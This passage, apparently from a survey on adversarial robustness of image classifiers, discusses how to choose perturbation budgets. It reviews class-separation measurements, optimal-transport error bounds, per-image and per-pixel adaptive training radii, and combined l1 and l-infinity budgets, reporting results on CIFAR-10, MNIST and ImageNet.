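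They first rescaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1. On this scale, κ was 0.72 for fours and fives from MNIST and 0.39 for airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, so the rule gives radii of 0.072 and 0.039. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28 before rescaling if its root-mean-square value is half the full range, so 0.039 corresponds to a radius of about 1.1 on the original scale. That is about twice RobustBench's ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and close to the 1.0 that Dong and colleagues used. The conversion is rough because rescaling also removes differences in overall brightness.

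Fawzi and colleagues did not derive the factor of ten. They described their rule and the earlier choices of radius as proxies for perceptibility and change of class. The choice of factor can change whether a classifier counts as robust. On the CIFAR-10 task, they tested five classifiers whose average smallest successful perturbation ranged from 0.03 to 0.06, and they judged all five not robust because these distances were far below κ. Only the classifier at 0.03 is clearly below κ/10, but all five are clearly below κ/5.

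Because κ is an average, the rule also gives an airplane image the same radius whether or not it closely resembles an automobile image.

The distance between classes also depends on the norm. In a toy example from the same paper, a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella are drawn so faintly that every pixel value differs by less than 0.11 between any two pictures, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 lets an attacker turn the basketball into the umbrella. An ℓ2 ball of the same volume around the basketball contains neither of the other pictures. For images that are nearly black and white, such as MNIST digits, Fawzi and colleagues thought ℓ∞ was probably the better choice.

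### Measured separations

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distance between classes instead of the average. They used the ℓ∞ norm and four datasets, including SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (only some of ImageNet's classes). For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances, in steps out of 255, and the attack radii they took as typical.

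| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Half the smaller distance | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 94 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 27 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 12 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 23 | 1.3 |

A radius passes their test if it is no more than half the smallest distance between classes. All four typical radii pass. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3, or 76.5 steps, also passes, but 0.4 does not. RobustBench's ImageNet radius of 4/255 and the 16/255 that Dong and colleagues used are both well below the limit for Restricted ImageNet. However, the full ImageNet dataset has more classes, and some of them may be closer together.

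For CIFAR-10, the limit is 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. A limit of a tenth of the smallest distance between classes, similar to the 2015 rule, would be only 5.4/255, which the usual budget exceeds.

A single labelling error can ruin a measurement based on the smallest distance. SVHN contained the same image twice with different labels, which makes the distance between classes zero and rules out every radius. Yang and colleagues removed that pair and one very noisy image from the 73,257 images before reporting the figure in the table. In Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. These removals seem reasonable, but they require human judgement, which the method was meant to avoid.

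### Why the distance must be twice the radius

If two images of different classes are less than 2r apart, the balls of radius r around them overlap, which is why Mangal and colleagues required that there be no such pairs as a condition for certification. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest known image can withstand every perturbation of size r, because the perturbed image is still at least as close to its original as to any image of another class.

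1. The distance from x′ to class y is at most r, because x itself is that close.
2. Every image of another class was at least 2r from x. Moving by r can reduce that distance by at most r, so it is still at least r.
3. No other class is therefore closer to x′ than y is. (A tie is possible only at the very edge of the ball.)

Yang and colleagues build the same classifier from a function that outputs, for each class, the image's distance to that class divided by r. Near the data, these outputs change by at most 1 when the image moves by r. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these datasets and attribute the observed trade-off to training methods. The robust networks they trained did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

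The proof applies only to images whose classes are already known. A new test image of a cat may be at least 56 steps from every training image of another class and still be closer to one of them than to any training cat, in which case the nearest-image classifier gets it wrong even without an attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the point more generally by constructing a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one. It argues that a robust one may still be impossible to learn from the available data. A defender may therefore be unable to train a network that withstands a given radius, even when the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

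### How much error a radius makes unavoidable

Yang and colleagues' test fails if even one pair of images is too close. A more informative measure is the share of images that even the best possible classifier must get wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) showed how to compute this share for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for matching an image of one class with an image of the other is 0 if their balls overlap and 1 if they do not.

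The computation takes k images from each class:

1. Compute all k² distances between images of different classes.
2. Mark each pair that is no more than twice the radius apart. An attacker can make the two images in such a pair identical.
3. Find the largest number of marked pairs, M, in which no image appears twice.

Any classifier must fail on at least one image in each of these pairs, so its error is at least M/(2k). With k = 2,000 images per class and M = 500 pairs, the error is at least 12.5%. Some classifier achieves this error on these images, so the bound cannot be improved. One mislabelled duplicate adds only one error instead of ruling out every radius.

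Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to the classes numbered 3 and 7 in each dataset. For MNIST, the unavoidable error in ℓ∞ was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, when an attacker can turn every image grey. For CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses, the error stayed at zero until the radius reached about 0.2, or 51/255, which is over six times the usual budget. It is also nearly twice the 27/255 at which the closest pair in Yang and colleagues' measurements would conflict. Yang and colleagues included all ten classes and the whole training set, so they were likely to find closer pairs.

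With more than two classes, balls around images from several classes can overlap at once. To handle this, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, list every group of images from different classes whose balls share a point. At that point, the probabilities that a classifier gives to the different classes add up to at most 1. They then solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the highest average probability of a correct answer that satisfies this limit for every group.

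Three equally common images from different classes can have balls that overlap in pairs without all three sharing a point. A classifier that guesses evenly between the two possible classes in each overlap is then right half the time on every image, so the unavoidable error is 50%. If all three balls share a point, the attacker can move every image there, and the unavoidable error rises to two thirds.

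Listing all the groups takes too long for large datasets, so Dai and colleagues also computed upper and lower estimates. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10, they report an unavoidable error of zero at ℓ2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0. At a radius of 3, they found about 3 million overlapping groups of three, so some error, possibly small, must be unavoidable. The result at 2.0 also covers the usual ℓ∞ budget, because a perturbation within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74.

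The networks of the time did far worse than these limits. The best certified CIFAR-10 networks that Dai and colleagues found had errors of 60% at a radius of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. Overlap between the images in the dataset explains none of the error at those radii. The bound is useful for diagnosing defences, but it leaves a wide range of radii to choose from when setting a budget.

Other researchers have extended the theory. In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) restate the problem as transport among several distributions, one for each class, and derive the best classifier and the best attack from the solution. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) computes similar limits for cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training, and tests using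 the best possible outputs as training labels.

### Three points on a line and radii that depend on the input

The closest pair of classes limits a single radius, even if every other image is far from its neighbours. Suppose a dataset has three points on a line, at 0, 1 and 10, each from a different class. The points at 0 and 1 are one unit apart, so no classifier can be robust at all three points for a radius above 0.5. The table shows the effect of larger radii when the three points are equally common.

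| Radius for every point | Overlapping balls | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 4.5 | Those around 0 and 1 | 1/3 |
| Above 4.5, up to 5 | Those around 0 and 1, and around 1 and 10 | 1/3 |
| Above 5 | All three | 2/3 |

The points at 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, but at a radius of 2 a deterministic classifier can be robust at only one of them. If it is robust at 0, it assigns everything within 2 of 0 to that point's class, so it misclassifies the point at 1 even without an attack.

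The point at 10 is nine units from its nearest neighbour and could have its own radius of 4.5. Each point can have a radius of half the distance to the nearest point of another class. Balls around points of different classes then never overlap, because their radii add up to at most the distance between their centres.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) develop the idea in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*. They start from the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a given data distribution. It is defined only where data can occur, so they extend each label into the surrounding space. The result, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier, can be thought of as the most robust classifier that loses no accuracy. In the three-point example, its boundaries are at 0.5 and 5.5.

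Each point then has a region that extends to the nearest boundary in every direction. The region around 1 runs from 0.5 to 5.5, so an attacker may move that point up to 0.5 to the left or 4.5 to the right. No ball centred on 1 can describe this region. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier is as accurate under attack within these regions as the Bayes optimal classifier is on unaltered inputs. Robustness defined this way does not reduce accuracy, at least for someone who knows the true distribution.

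In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Chowdhury and Urner construct tasks in which the best classifier for a fixed radius differs drastically from the most accurate one. They propose that the required robustness should instead adapt to the margins between classes in the data. They define a loss that adapts in this way, and a version of it that can be computed from a finite dataset. This second version suggests a form of data augmentation that expands each training point by its own amount, much like later training methods that use a separate radius for each image.

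### Images that are missing from the dataset

All these calculations use the nearest collected image of another class, which may be much further away than the nearest possible one. Adding images to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance between classes but cannot increase it. If we added a point at 8 from the same class as the point at 1, the radius for the point at 10 would fall from 4.5 to 1.

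Human tests show that the separation rule can allow too large a radius for real images. The closest two MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the rule allows a radius of 0.37. In the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, however, people read at least a fifth of the digits as a different number after changes of at most 0.3. Adding one of these misread digits to the dataset under its new class would put two classes at most 0.3 apart and lower the permitted radius to 0.15 or less.

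Similarly, the rule allows a radius of 0.106 on CIFAR-10, although attacks at 0.1 in the study by Sharif and colleagues probably made many images unrecognisable. The distances between classes don't measure this kind of damage, because a dataset of labelled objects contains few unrecognisable images.

The ℓ∞ norm makes the problem worse, because two nearly identical pictures count as far apart if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other. Two classes can therefore be far apart in ℓ∞ distance and still look alike.

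Collecting more images would not produce a better radius. Someone could redraw a 3 as a 5 in hundreds of tiny steps and ask people to label every version. If the labels changed directly from 3 to 5, two almost identical images would have different classes, and the permitted radius would shrink almost to zero. The distance between classes gives a useful radius only if the researcher decides which borderline images the task will include.

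Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the collected images, not the whole distribution. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets, so a classifier could still score highly on those sets. This is a fair point about benchmark scores, but it does not show that an attacked image keeps its true label, because the nearest-image classifier would keep its original answer even if people now saw the image as something else.

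Pydi and Jog tried to correct for the missing images in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019). They noted that even if the unavoidable error is zero on a finite sample, it may not be zero for the true distribution at large radii. They therefore replaced each image with a Gaussian distribution of random variations around it and computed lower bounds on the error for these distributions. Gaussian distributions overlap everywhere, so some error is unavoidable at every radius, though it may be tiny. Its size depends on the width the researcher chooses for the Gaussians. Random pixel noise is also a poor substitute for the missing images, since it seldom makes a picture of a cat look anything like a dog.

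In some tasks, classes overlap, so the same input can belong to more than one class. In one experiment in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024), this overlap limits any classifier to 91.46% accuracy before any attack. An ordinary network reached 91.23%. Certified training lowered accuracy to 89.66%, with a certified robust accuracy of 84.24%. The paper finds that the unavoidable error under attack is consistently well above the error from overlap alone, and suggests that such large reductions in accuracy may call for rethinking the robustness requirement.

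Missing images are also a problem when the radius depends on the input, especially for the images that receive the largest radii. An image can be far from every other class because its class is distinctive, or because the dataset lacks images of the things that resemble it. The distances look the same in both cases, so a rare kind of bird could receive a large radius only because the dataset contains few pictures of anything similar.

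## Choosing the radius for training, for all images or image by image

The training radius need not equal the test radius. The test radius sets how large a perturbation the model must withstand, so it should follow from what the budget represents. The training radius is a hyperparameter, like the number of epochs, and researchers can choose whichever value gives the best model. On CIFAR-10, they usually set both to 8/255.

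### What a larger training radius costs

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ∞ radii and attacked each one at many radii. The attacks combined PGD from ten random starts with perturbations designed against 31 other networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, with radii in units of 1/255.

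| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 4 | At 8 | At 12 | At 16 | At 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 24, reached gradually | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 |

Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy by 16 points on clean images and by 10 points against attacks at 4/255. It raised accuracy by 10 points against attacks at 16/255 and made almost no difference at 8/255. A researcher who only needs robustness at 8/255 therefore has little reason to train at 16/255.

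Training at 24/255 failed completely, because the network's clean accuracy was about the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. At an attack radius of 24/255, it still did as well as the network whose training radius was raised gradually to 24/255. A network that gives nearly every image the same label is hard to fool, so robust accuracy at a large radius is a poor guide to choosing the training radius unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

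Ding and colleagues explain the failure in terms of the margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. Suppose an image's margin is 3 steps. Training at 24 steps lowers the loss at 24 steps, but the network may still misclassify the image at that size, and the margin may even shrink to 2 steps. Training at a radius below the margin, by contrast, raises a lower bound on the margin. Ding and colleagues therefore raised the radius from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images), and the network learned. The same gradual increase might have worked for the MNIST defence that Sharma and Chen retrained at 0.4.

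With some training methods, training at a larger radius does not improve accuracy against attacks at that radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained networks with four methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. With standard adversarial training, the larger radius raised accuracy at 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. With TRADES, which penalises the network when an attack changes its output, accuracy at 16/255 fell from 19.3% to 10.1%, and clean accuracy also fell.

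The clean accuracy lost at a given radius also depends on the task. In the experiments by Redgrave and Czajka, standard adversarial training at 8/255 lowered a large CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 93.6% to 83.9%. On photographs of 200 bird species, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 34.6%. Telling similar birds apart depends on fine detail, which noise of this size may hide. The bird dataset's smaller training set, about 6,000 images compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10, may also contribute.

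Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared training radii of 4/255 and 8/255 in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They used five sets of medical images, which included tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound scans, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks trained at 8/255 consistently scored slightly lower on unaltered test images than those trained at 4/255. The comparison covers only unaltered images, so it doesn't show any benefits the larger radius may have on perturbed ones.

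Even a radius of 4/255 lowered accuracy substantially on some of these tasks. On the tissue slides, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. On the same slides with blur, noise, compression and similar damage, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8%, and the pattern was the same on most of the other tasks. A hospital that expects no attackers might therefore still want adversarial training. It could choose the radius by testing several on images with the kinds of damage its own scanners produce.

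### Training at 16/255 without insisting on the old label

Standard adversarial training demands the original label for every image in the ball. Addepalli and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. The training program still tells the network that the answer is "frog". They blame this conflict for the large loss of clean accuracy at 16/255, and their method relaxes the demand when the radius becomes large:

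1. Train at 4/255 for the first quarter of the epochs, then raise the radius steadily until it reaches 16/255 at the end.
2. While the radius is below 12/255, attack each image as usual and train the network to give the attacked image the same output as the clean one.
3. Above 12/255, treat half the images as possibly changing class. Attack each of them at a reference radius of 16/255 or more, then shrink the perturbation to the current radius. The target is a weighted average of the network's outputs for the clean image and for the image at the reference radius.
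4. Attack the other half with a penalty on LPIPS distance, so that the perturbation raises the loss while the picture keeps its appearance. The target is the output for the clean image.

Suppose the network's output is 90% "frog" and 5% "deer" for the clean frog image, and 30% "frog" and 60% "deer" for the version at the reference radius. If the clean output has a weight of 0.8 and the other a weight of 0.2, the target is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer", so training no longer pushes the network to ignore the deer-like features completely.

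The method uses the network's own output in place of a person's judgement, because nobody could label new attacked images throughout training. Addepalli and colleagues justify this by noting that perturbations designed on a robust network tend to make an image resemble another class. Gaziv and colleagues later confirmed this effect with human viewers, but with much larger perturbations and bigger photographs. The network's output is least reliable as a substitute early in training, when the network is least robust, and the method does not use it then.

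They require the original label up to 12/255 because they judged from example images that such perturbations are imperceptible. That is optimistic, since Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of CIFAR-10 images that no longer showed their original class at 8/255.

On a small network, the method reached 80.2% accuracy on clean images, 50.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.1% at 16/255. The best comparison method, AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, reached 80.5%, 49.9% and 19.2%. On a larger network, the method beat AWP by 1.9 points at 8/255 and 3.5 at 16/255, with almost the same clean accuracy.

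Softer labels account for only part of this success. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a version that kept the rest of the method but required the original output everywhere and dropped the LPIPS penalty. Its clean accuracy was 77.2%, about 3 points below the full method but well above the 71.6% that AWP reached when trained at 16/255. Other parts of the recipe, such as the gradual increase in the radius, probably explain most of the difference.

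The stricter version also scored 2.2 points higher than the full method at 16/255 against a strong gradient-based attack. Some of those points may come from images that no longer show their original class, where keeping the old label is a mistake. Addepalli and colleagues therefore prefer to test at 16/255 with two gradient-free attacks, which they consider much less likely to change what people see, though they did not check this with a panel of viewers.

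### Raising and lowering the radius for each image

A single training radius may be too large for one image and needlessly small for another. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) argues that the ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 bird contains pictures of a deer, so a network that labels everything in the ball as a bird must misclassify those deer. The deer pictures are not in the training set, so this claim is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the closest training images of different classes are 54/255 apart.

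Ideally, each image would get the largest radius whose ball contains no image of another class. Nobody knows that radius, so the algorithm adjusts it according to whether an attack succeeds:

1. Train for a warm-up period, usually 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, with the same radius for every image.
2. In each later epoch, take the image's stored radius ε and attack the image at ε + γ, where γ is a small fixed step. If the network still answers correctly, choose ε + γ.
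3. Otherwise attack at ε. If the network answers correctly, choose ε, and if not, choose ε − γ.
4. Store a weighted average of the old radius and the chosen one, to stop it from jumping around.
5. Attack the image at the stored radius and train on the result. If the network misclassifies even the clean image, train on the clean image instead.

The table follows the bird through four epochs, using invented numbers. The step γ is 2/255, and the old and chosen radii have equal weight in the average. All values in the table are in units of 1/255.

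| Epoch after warm-up | Stored radius | Attack results | Chosen radius | New stored radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Network fails at 10 and at 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | Network fails at 9 and at 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | Network fails at 8 but not at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Network withstands 8 | 8 | 7 |

An easy image, such as a deer against a plain background, would withstand every attack in these epochs, and its radius would grow from 8 to 12.

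Without the warm-up, the radii would collapse at the start of training, because an untrained network's predictions are close to random and nearly every attack succeeds. A small network trained without the warm-up reached 89.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.1% under attack at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 41.2% with it.

Standard adversarial training at a fixed radius of 8/255 gave the same network 83.2% clean accuracy and 42.4% robust accuracy. The adaptive method raised clean accuracy by 4 points and lowered robust accuracy by about one point. Lowering the fixed radius would also have raised clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Their adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of the fixed-radius networks.

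On CIFAR-100, the small network's accuracy rose 8.8 points on clean images and fell 2.8 points under attack. A larger CIFAR-10 network improved on both measures, but its accuracy against perturbations designed using a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Balaji and colleagues compared their method with a fixed radius of 16/255, using attacks that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. For ResNet-50, the adaptive method raised clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and accuracy at 4/255 from 50.9% to 61.5%, but accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.8% to 22.7%. A network trained at a fixed radius smaller than 16/255 might have shown the same pattern. The fixed-radius network was almost as accurate under attacks at 4/255 as on clean images, which suggests that its training radius was much larger than it needed to be to resist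 attacks of that size.

### Training at the edge of the margin

Ding and colleagues measure each image's margin directly instead of moving towards it in steps. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), tries to increase every margin until it reaches a chosen limit, d_max:

1. Separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it does not. Train on the misclassified ones without a perturbation.
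2. For each correctly classified image, run PGD at the length stored from its last visit.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and search along it for the length at which the answer changes. Repeatedly halving the interval finds this length quickly.
4. Store the length. If it is below d_max, add the image at that exact distance to the training batch.
5. Update the network on the perturbed images, with some weight on the clean versions too.

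Suppose the bird's stored length is 8 steps and PGD succeeds. The program then tries 4 steps (the answer is right), 6 (wrong) and 5 (right), and settles on 5.5. Training at this point pushes the boundary outwards, so the search might find 6 steps next time. If d_max were 32, an image that withstands 40 steps would contribute only its clean version.

The limit d_max is much easier to choose than a fixed training radius. Training at a fixed 24/255 failed, but MMA with a d_max of 32/255 reached 84.4% accuracy on clean images, 47.2% at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Training at a fixed 8/255 reached 85.1%, 46.5% and 12.3% on the same tests. Reducing MMA's d_max to 12/255 raised clean accuracy to 88.6% and lowered accuracy at 8/255 to 43.4%.

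Ding and colleagues also tracked margins during training in ℓ2. After standard training at a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images had margins below 0.05, while many others had margins above 2.5. Training had made the network more robust on images that were already easy but had helped little on the hard ones. With MMA, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%.

Customised adversarial training, from *CAT* (2020), adapts both the radius and the training label to each image. It makes sense to change them together, because "certainly a bird" may not be the right label for a strongly perturbed picture of a bird. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists the method's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 73.4%, compared with 45.8% for the standard method. The 73.4% was measured against PGD with 20 steps. The best network of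 2024 scored about the same under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the 2020 result needs confirmation with an attack stronger than PGD.

### Radii from the network's confidence, and the AutoAttack results

Searching for each image's radius takes time. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, compute it with a formula instead. Let d be the probability that the network gives the correct class of the clean image, minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The radius for that image is

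$$\varepsilon_i = e^{\alpha d}\cdot \frac{8}{255}$$

where α controls how much the radii vary. The procedure has two phases:

1. Train at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs.
2. In the remaining epochs, compute d and the radius for each image, attack it at that radius and train on the result.

For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, α was 0.58. If the network assigns a picture of a bird a 50% probability of "bird" and 40% of "deer", d is 0.1 and the radius is 8.5 steps. If the probabilities are 30% and 60%, d is −0.3 and the radius falls to 6.7 steps. A clear picture with a d of 0.9 gets a radius of 13.5 steps. In one trained network, the radii ranged from about 4.6 to 14.1 steps. A second formula in the paper uses the spread of all the probabilities and never gives a radius below 8 steps.

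Unlike MMA, the formula can perturb an image well past the point where the network starts to misclassify it. Fakorede and colleagues argue that easy images need such large perturbations to have much effect on training.

They compared their method with standard training and with MMA on the same large CIFAR-10 architecture. The attack radius was 8/255, and the table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

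| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.2 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
| MMA | 86.3 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| Confidence formula, α = 0.10 | 88.9 | 56.3 | 51.7 |
| Confidence formula, α = 0.58 | 86.8 | 59.2 | 54.2 |

MMA was one point better than standard training under PGD and seven points worse under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues ran the comparison for their own competing method, with their own learning rate and batch size, so MMA might do somewhat better with other settings. Still, MMA scored 12.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which clearly suggests that PGD overestimated its robustness.

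Ding and colleagues had noticed a possible cause. When they trained only on images at the boundary, the loss hardly changed between the clean and attacked images, which left PGD with little gradient to follow. They added clean images to the training loss to correct this, and a gradient-free attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The AutoAttack result suggests that the problem remained. The gains of Balaji and colleagues and of *CAT* were also measured with PGD, so they may be too high for the same reason.

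The confidence formula's advantage persisted under AutoAttack, but the table shows that part of it comes from the first phase. With α at 0.10, the radii in the second phase vary only between about 7 and 9 steps, which is close to ordinary training at 8/255. The network trained this way still had nearly 3 points more clean accuracy than the standard one, with about the same robustness. Training at 4/255 for most of the run therefore seems almost enough by itself to protect clean accuracy.

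Raising α from 0.10 to 0.58 then raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points. It also increased the average radius, because most training images have a positive d. A comparison with a fixed radius of about 12/255 after the same first phase would show whether varying the radius from image to image matters.

### Budgets that vary from pixel to pixel

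A training budget can also differ between parts of the same image, and two recent methods do this in opposite ways. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) introduces PART, which lowers the budget for regions that rarely influence the classification. The attack during training then concentrates on the regions that matter most for the classification, so the network has to become robust there.

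Redgrave and Czajka set the budget to zero inside the important regions and leave it at 8/255 elsewhere. They reason that some fragile details are useful for recognising an object, and that standard adversarial training stops the network from learning them. Their method, SIP-AT, works as follows:

1. Make a map of the important parts of each image. A person can draw it, or a program can select the smallest set of colour values that accounts for half of a trained network's total gradient.
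2. Attack the whole image as usual.
3. Erase the perturbation wherever the map marks the image as important.
4. Train on the result.

At test time, the attacker may change every pixel. The table shows Redgrave and Czajka's CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, again as the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
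|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7 | 0 | 93.6 | 0 |
| Standard adversarial | 74.4 | 28.4 | 83.9 | 45.5 |
| PART | 80.0 | 34.9 | 78.5 | 33.8 |
| SIP-AT | 82.3 | 35.1 | 86.1 | 36.5 |

Both methods beat standard adversarial training by more than 6 points under attack on the small network, but lost 9 points or more on the large one. Because the methods follow opposite rules about where to reduce the perturbation, these similar effects suggest that location is not decisive. Both rules reduce the total amount of perturbation in training, which may matter more than where they reduce it. Erasing the perturbation in randomly chosen regions of the same size would test this.

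The small network's baseline was also weak. Fakorede and colleagues report 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a standard ResNet-18 trained at the same radius, almost 20 points higher than the figure in the table. The gains of both pixel-based methods on ResNet-18 may therefore disappear with a better training recipe.

SIP-AT compares better with standard training at small radii. On the large network, it scored 81.3% at 1/255, compared with 80.1% for standard training. The two were about equal at 2/255, and SIP-AT was 3 points behind at 4/255. It may suit a defender who cares mainly about clean accuracy and very small perturbations, but not one who has to meet the usual 8/255 budget.

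On the bird photographs, the source of the map made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with human outlines of the birds scored 52.3% on clean images and 19.6% at 4/255. With maps from a network, it scored 57.2% and 13.7%. Some of the network's maps included objects next to the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. A feeder helps predict that the bird is a hummingbird, which may explain the higher clean accuracy.

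### What a model's own margin measures

Three of the methods for choosing a radius per image rely on the network's own answers or confidence. In the invented example, the first method gave the bird a radius of 7 steps, MMA gave it 5.5 and the confidence formula gave it 8.5. The bird's radius also rose during training, although the photograph stayed the same. These radii depend on the current network and the algorithm, and they don't limit what an attacker can do to the picture.

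Balaji and colleagues reply that the radii also reflect properties of the images. Pictures with small radii often looked ambiguous to them and visibly changed class after an attack at 16/255, while those with large radii kept a clear class. This is plausible because a picture halfway between a bird and a deer is hard for both people and networks to classify. However, they inspected samples themselves and did not measure how closely the radii match human judgement.

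An attack can succeed because the picture now shows a deer or because the network misclassifies a picture that still shows a bird. The algorithm lowers the radius in both cases, though only the first justifies it. Ratings collected by Bartoldson and colleagues give a rough idea of how often each happens. Their network was the most robust on CIFAR-10 in 2024, and the panel still accepted the original class for 72% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. An algorithm that shrank the radius after every failure would usually have done so without justification. Networks from 2019 failed far more often, so real changes of class probably made up an even smaller share of their failures.

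A poorly justified training radius can still produce a good model, so researchers can train with any radii they like, provided that they test at a radius chosen on other grounds. All the methods here were tested at fixed radii, and those tests revealed the weakness of MMA and the 13-point loss at 16/255 on ImageNet. The objection would rule out testing at the same radii used for training, because if each image's test radius were slightly below the network's own margin, even an undefended network would score as well under attack as on clean images.

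Attackers can often choose which image to start from, so they also benefit from images on which the network is weak. Training with a smaller radius on those images may raise average accuracy but leave attackers with easier targets.

An image's contrast could be used to set its radius. Addepalli and colleagues found in their examples that high-contrast CIFAR-10 images kept their class under large perturbations, while low-contrast ones changed class at smaller radii. Contrast is computed from the image alone, so it doesn't depend on the network. Researchers would still have to ask people at what radius images with each level of contrast change class, since the evidence so far comes from looking at a selection of attacked images.

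## Replacing the norm with another measure of change

A pixel norm measures distance the same way even when each image has its own radius. In the goldfinch example from Tramèr and colleagues, adding imperceptible noise changes the image by the same ℓ2 distance as replacing the bird with a pineapple, so any radius that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple. Researchers have therefore tried other measures of change. Each one needs a method for keeping attacks within a limit, and someone still has to choose that limit.

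### A total budget with a cap on each value

The smallest departure from the usual budget is to impose two norms at once. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, from October 2026, does this with a total ℓ1 budget B and a cap c on each value:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c$$

With B = 4 and no cap, an attacker can turn four values from black to white. With a cap of 16/255, the same total allows about 64 changes of 16 steps each.

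After every step, the attack moves to the nearest perturbation that meets both limits. It shrinks every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and then reduces any change still above the cap c to c. It adjusts λ until the total is within the budget B. Suppose a step produces changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with B = 0.6 and c = 0.3. The cap alone gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. Shrinking by λ = 0.05 before applying the cap gives 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 0.6.

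Ordinary networks remain easy to fool under both limits. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset in the paper, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. With B = 4, one attack fooled a large CIFAR-10 network on 96.9% of images without a cap and on 93.0% with a cap of 8/255. The capped perturbations all lie inside the customary 8/255 ball and use at most about 4% of the total change it allows. The network's failure at 8/255 therefore does not depend on the attacker changing every value by the full amount.

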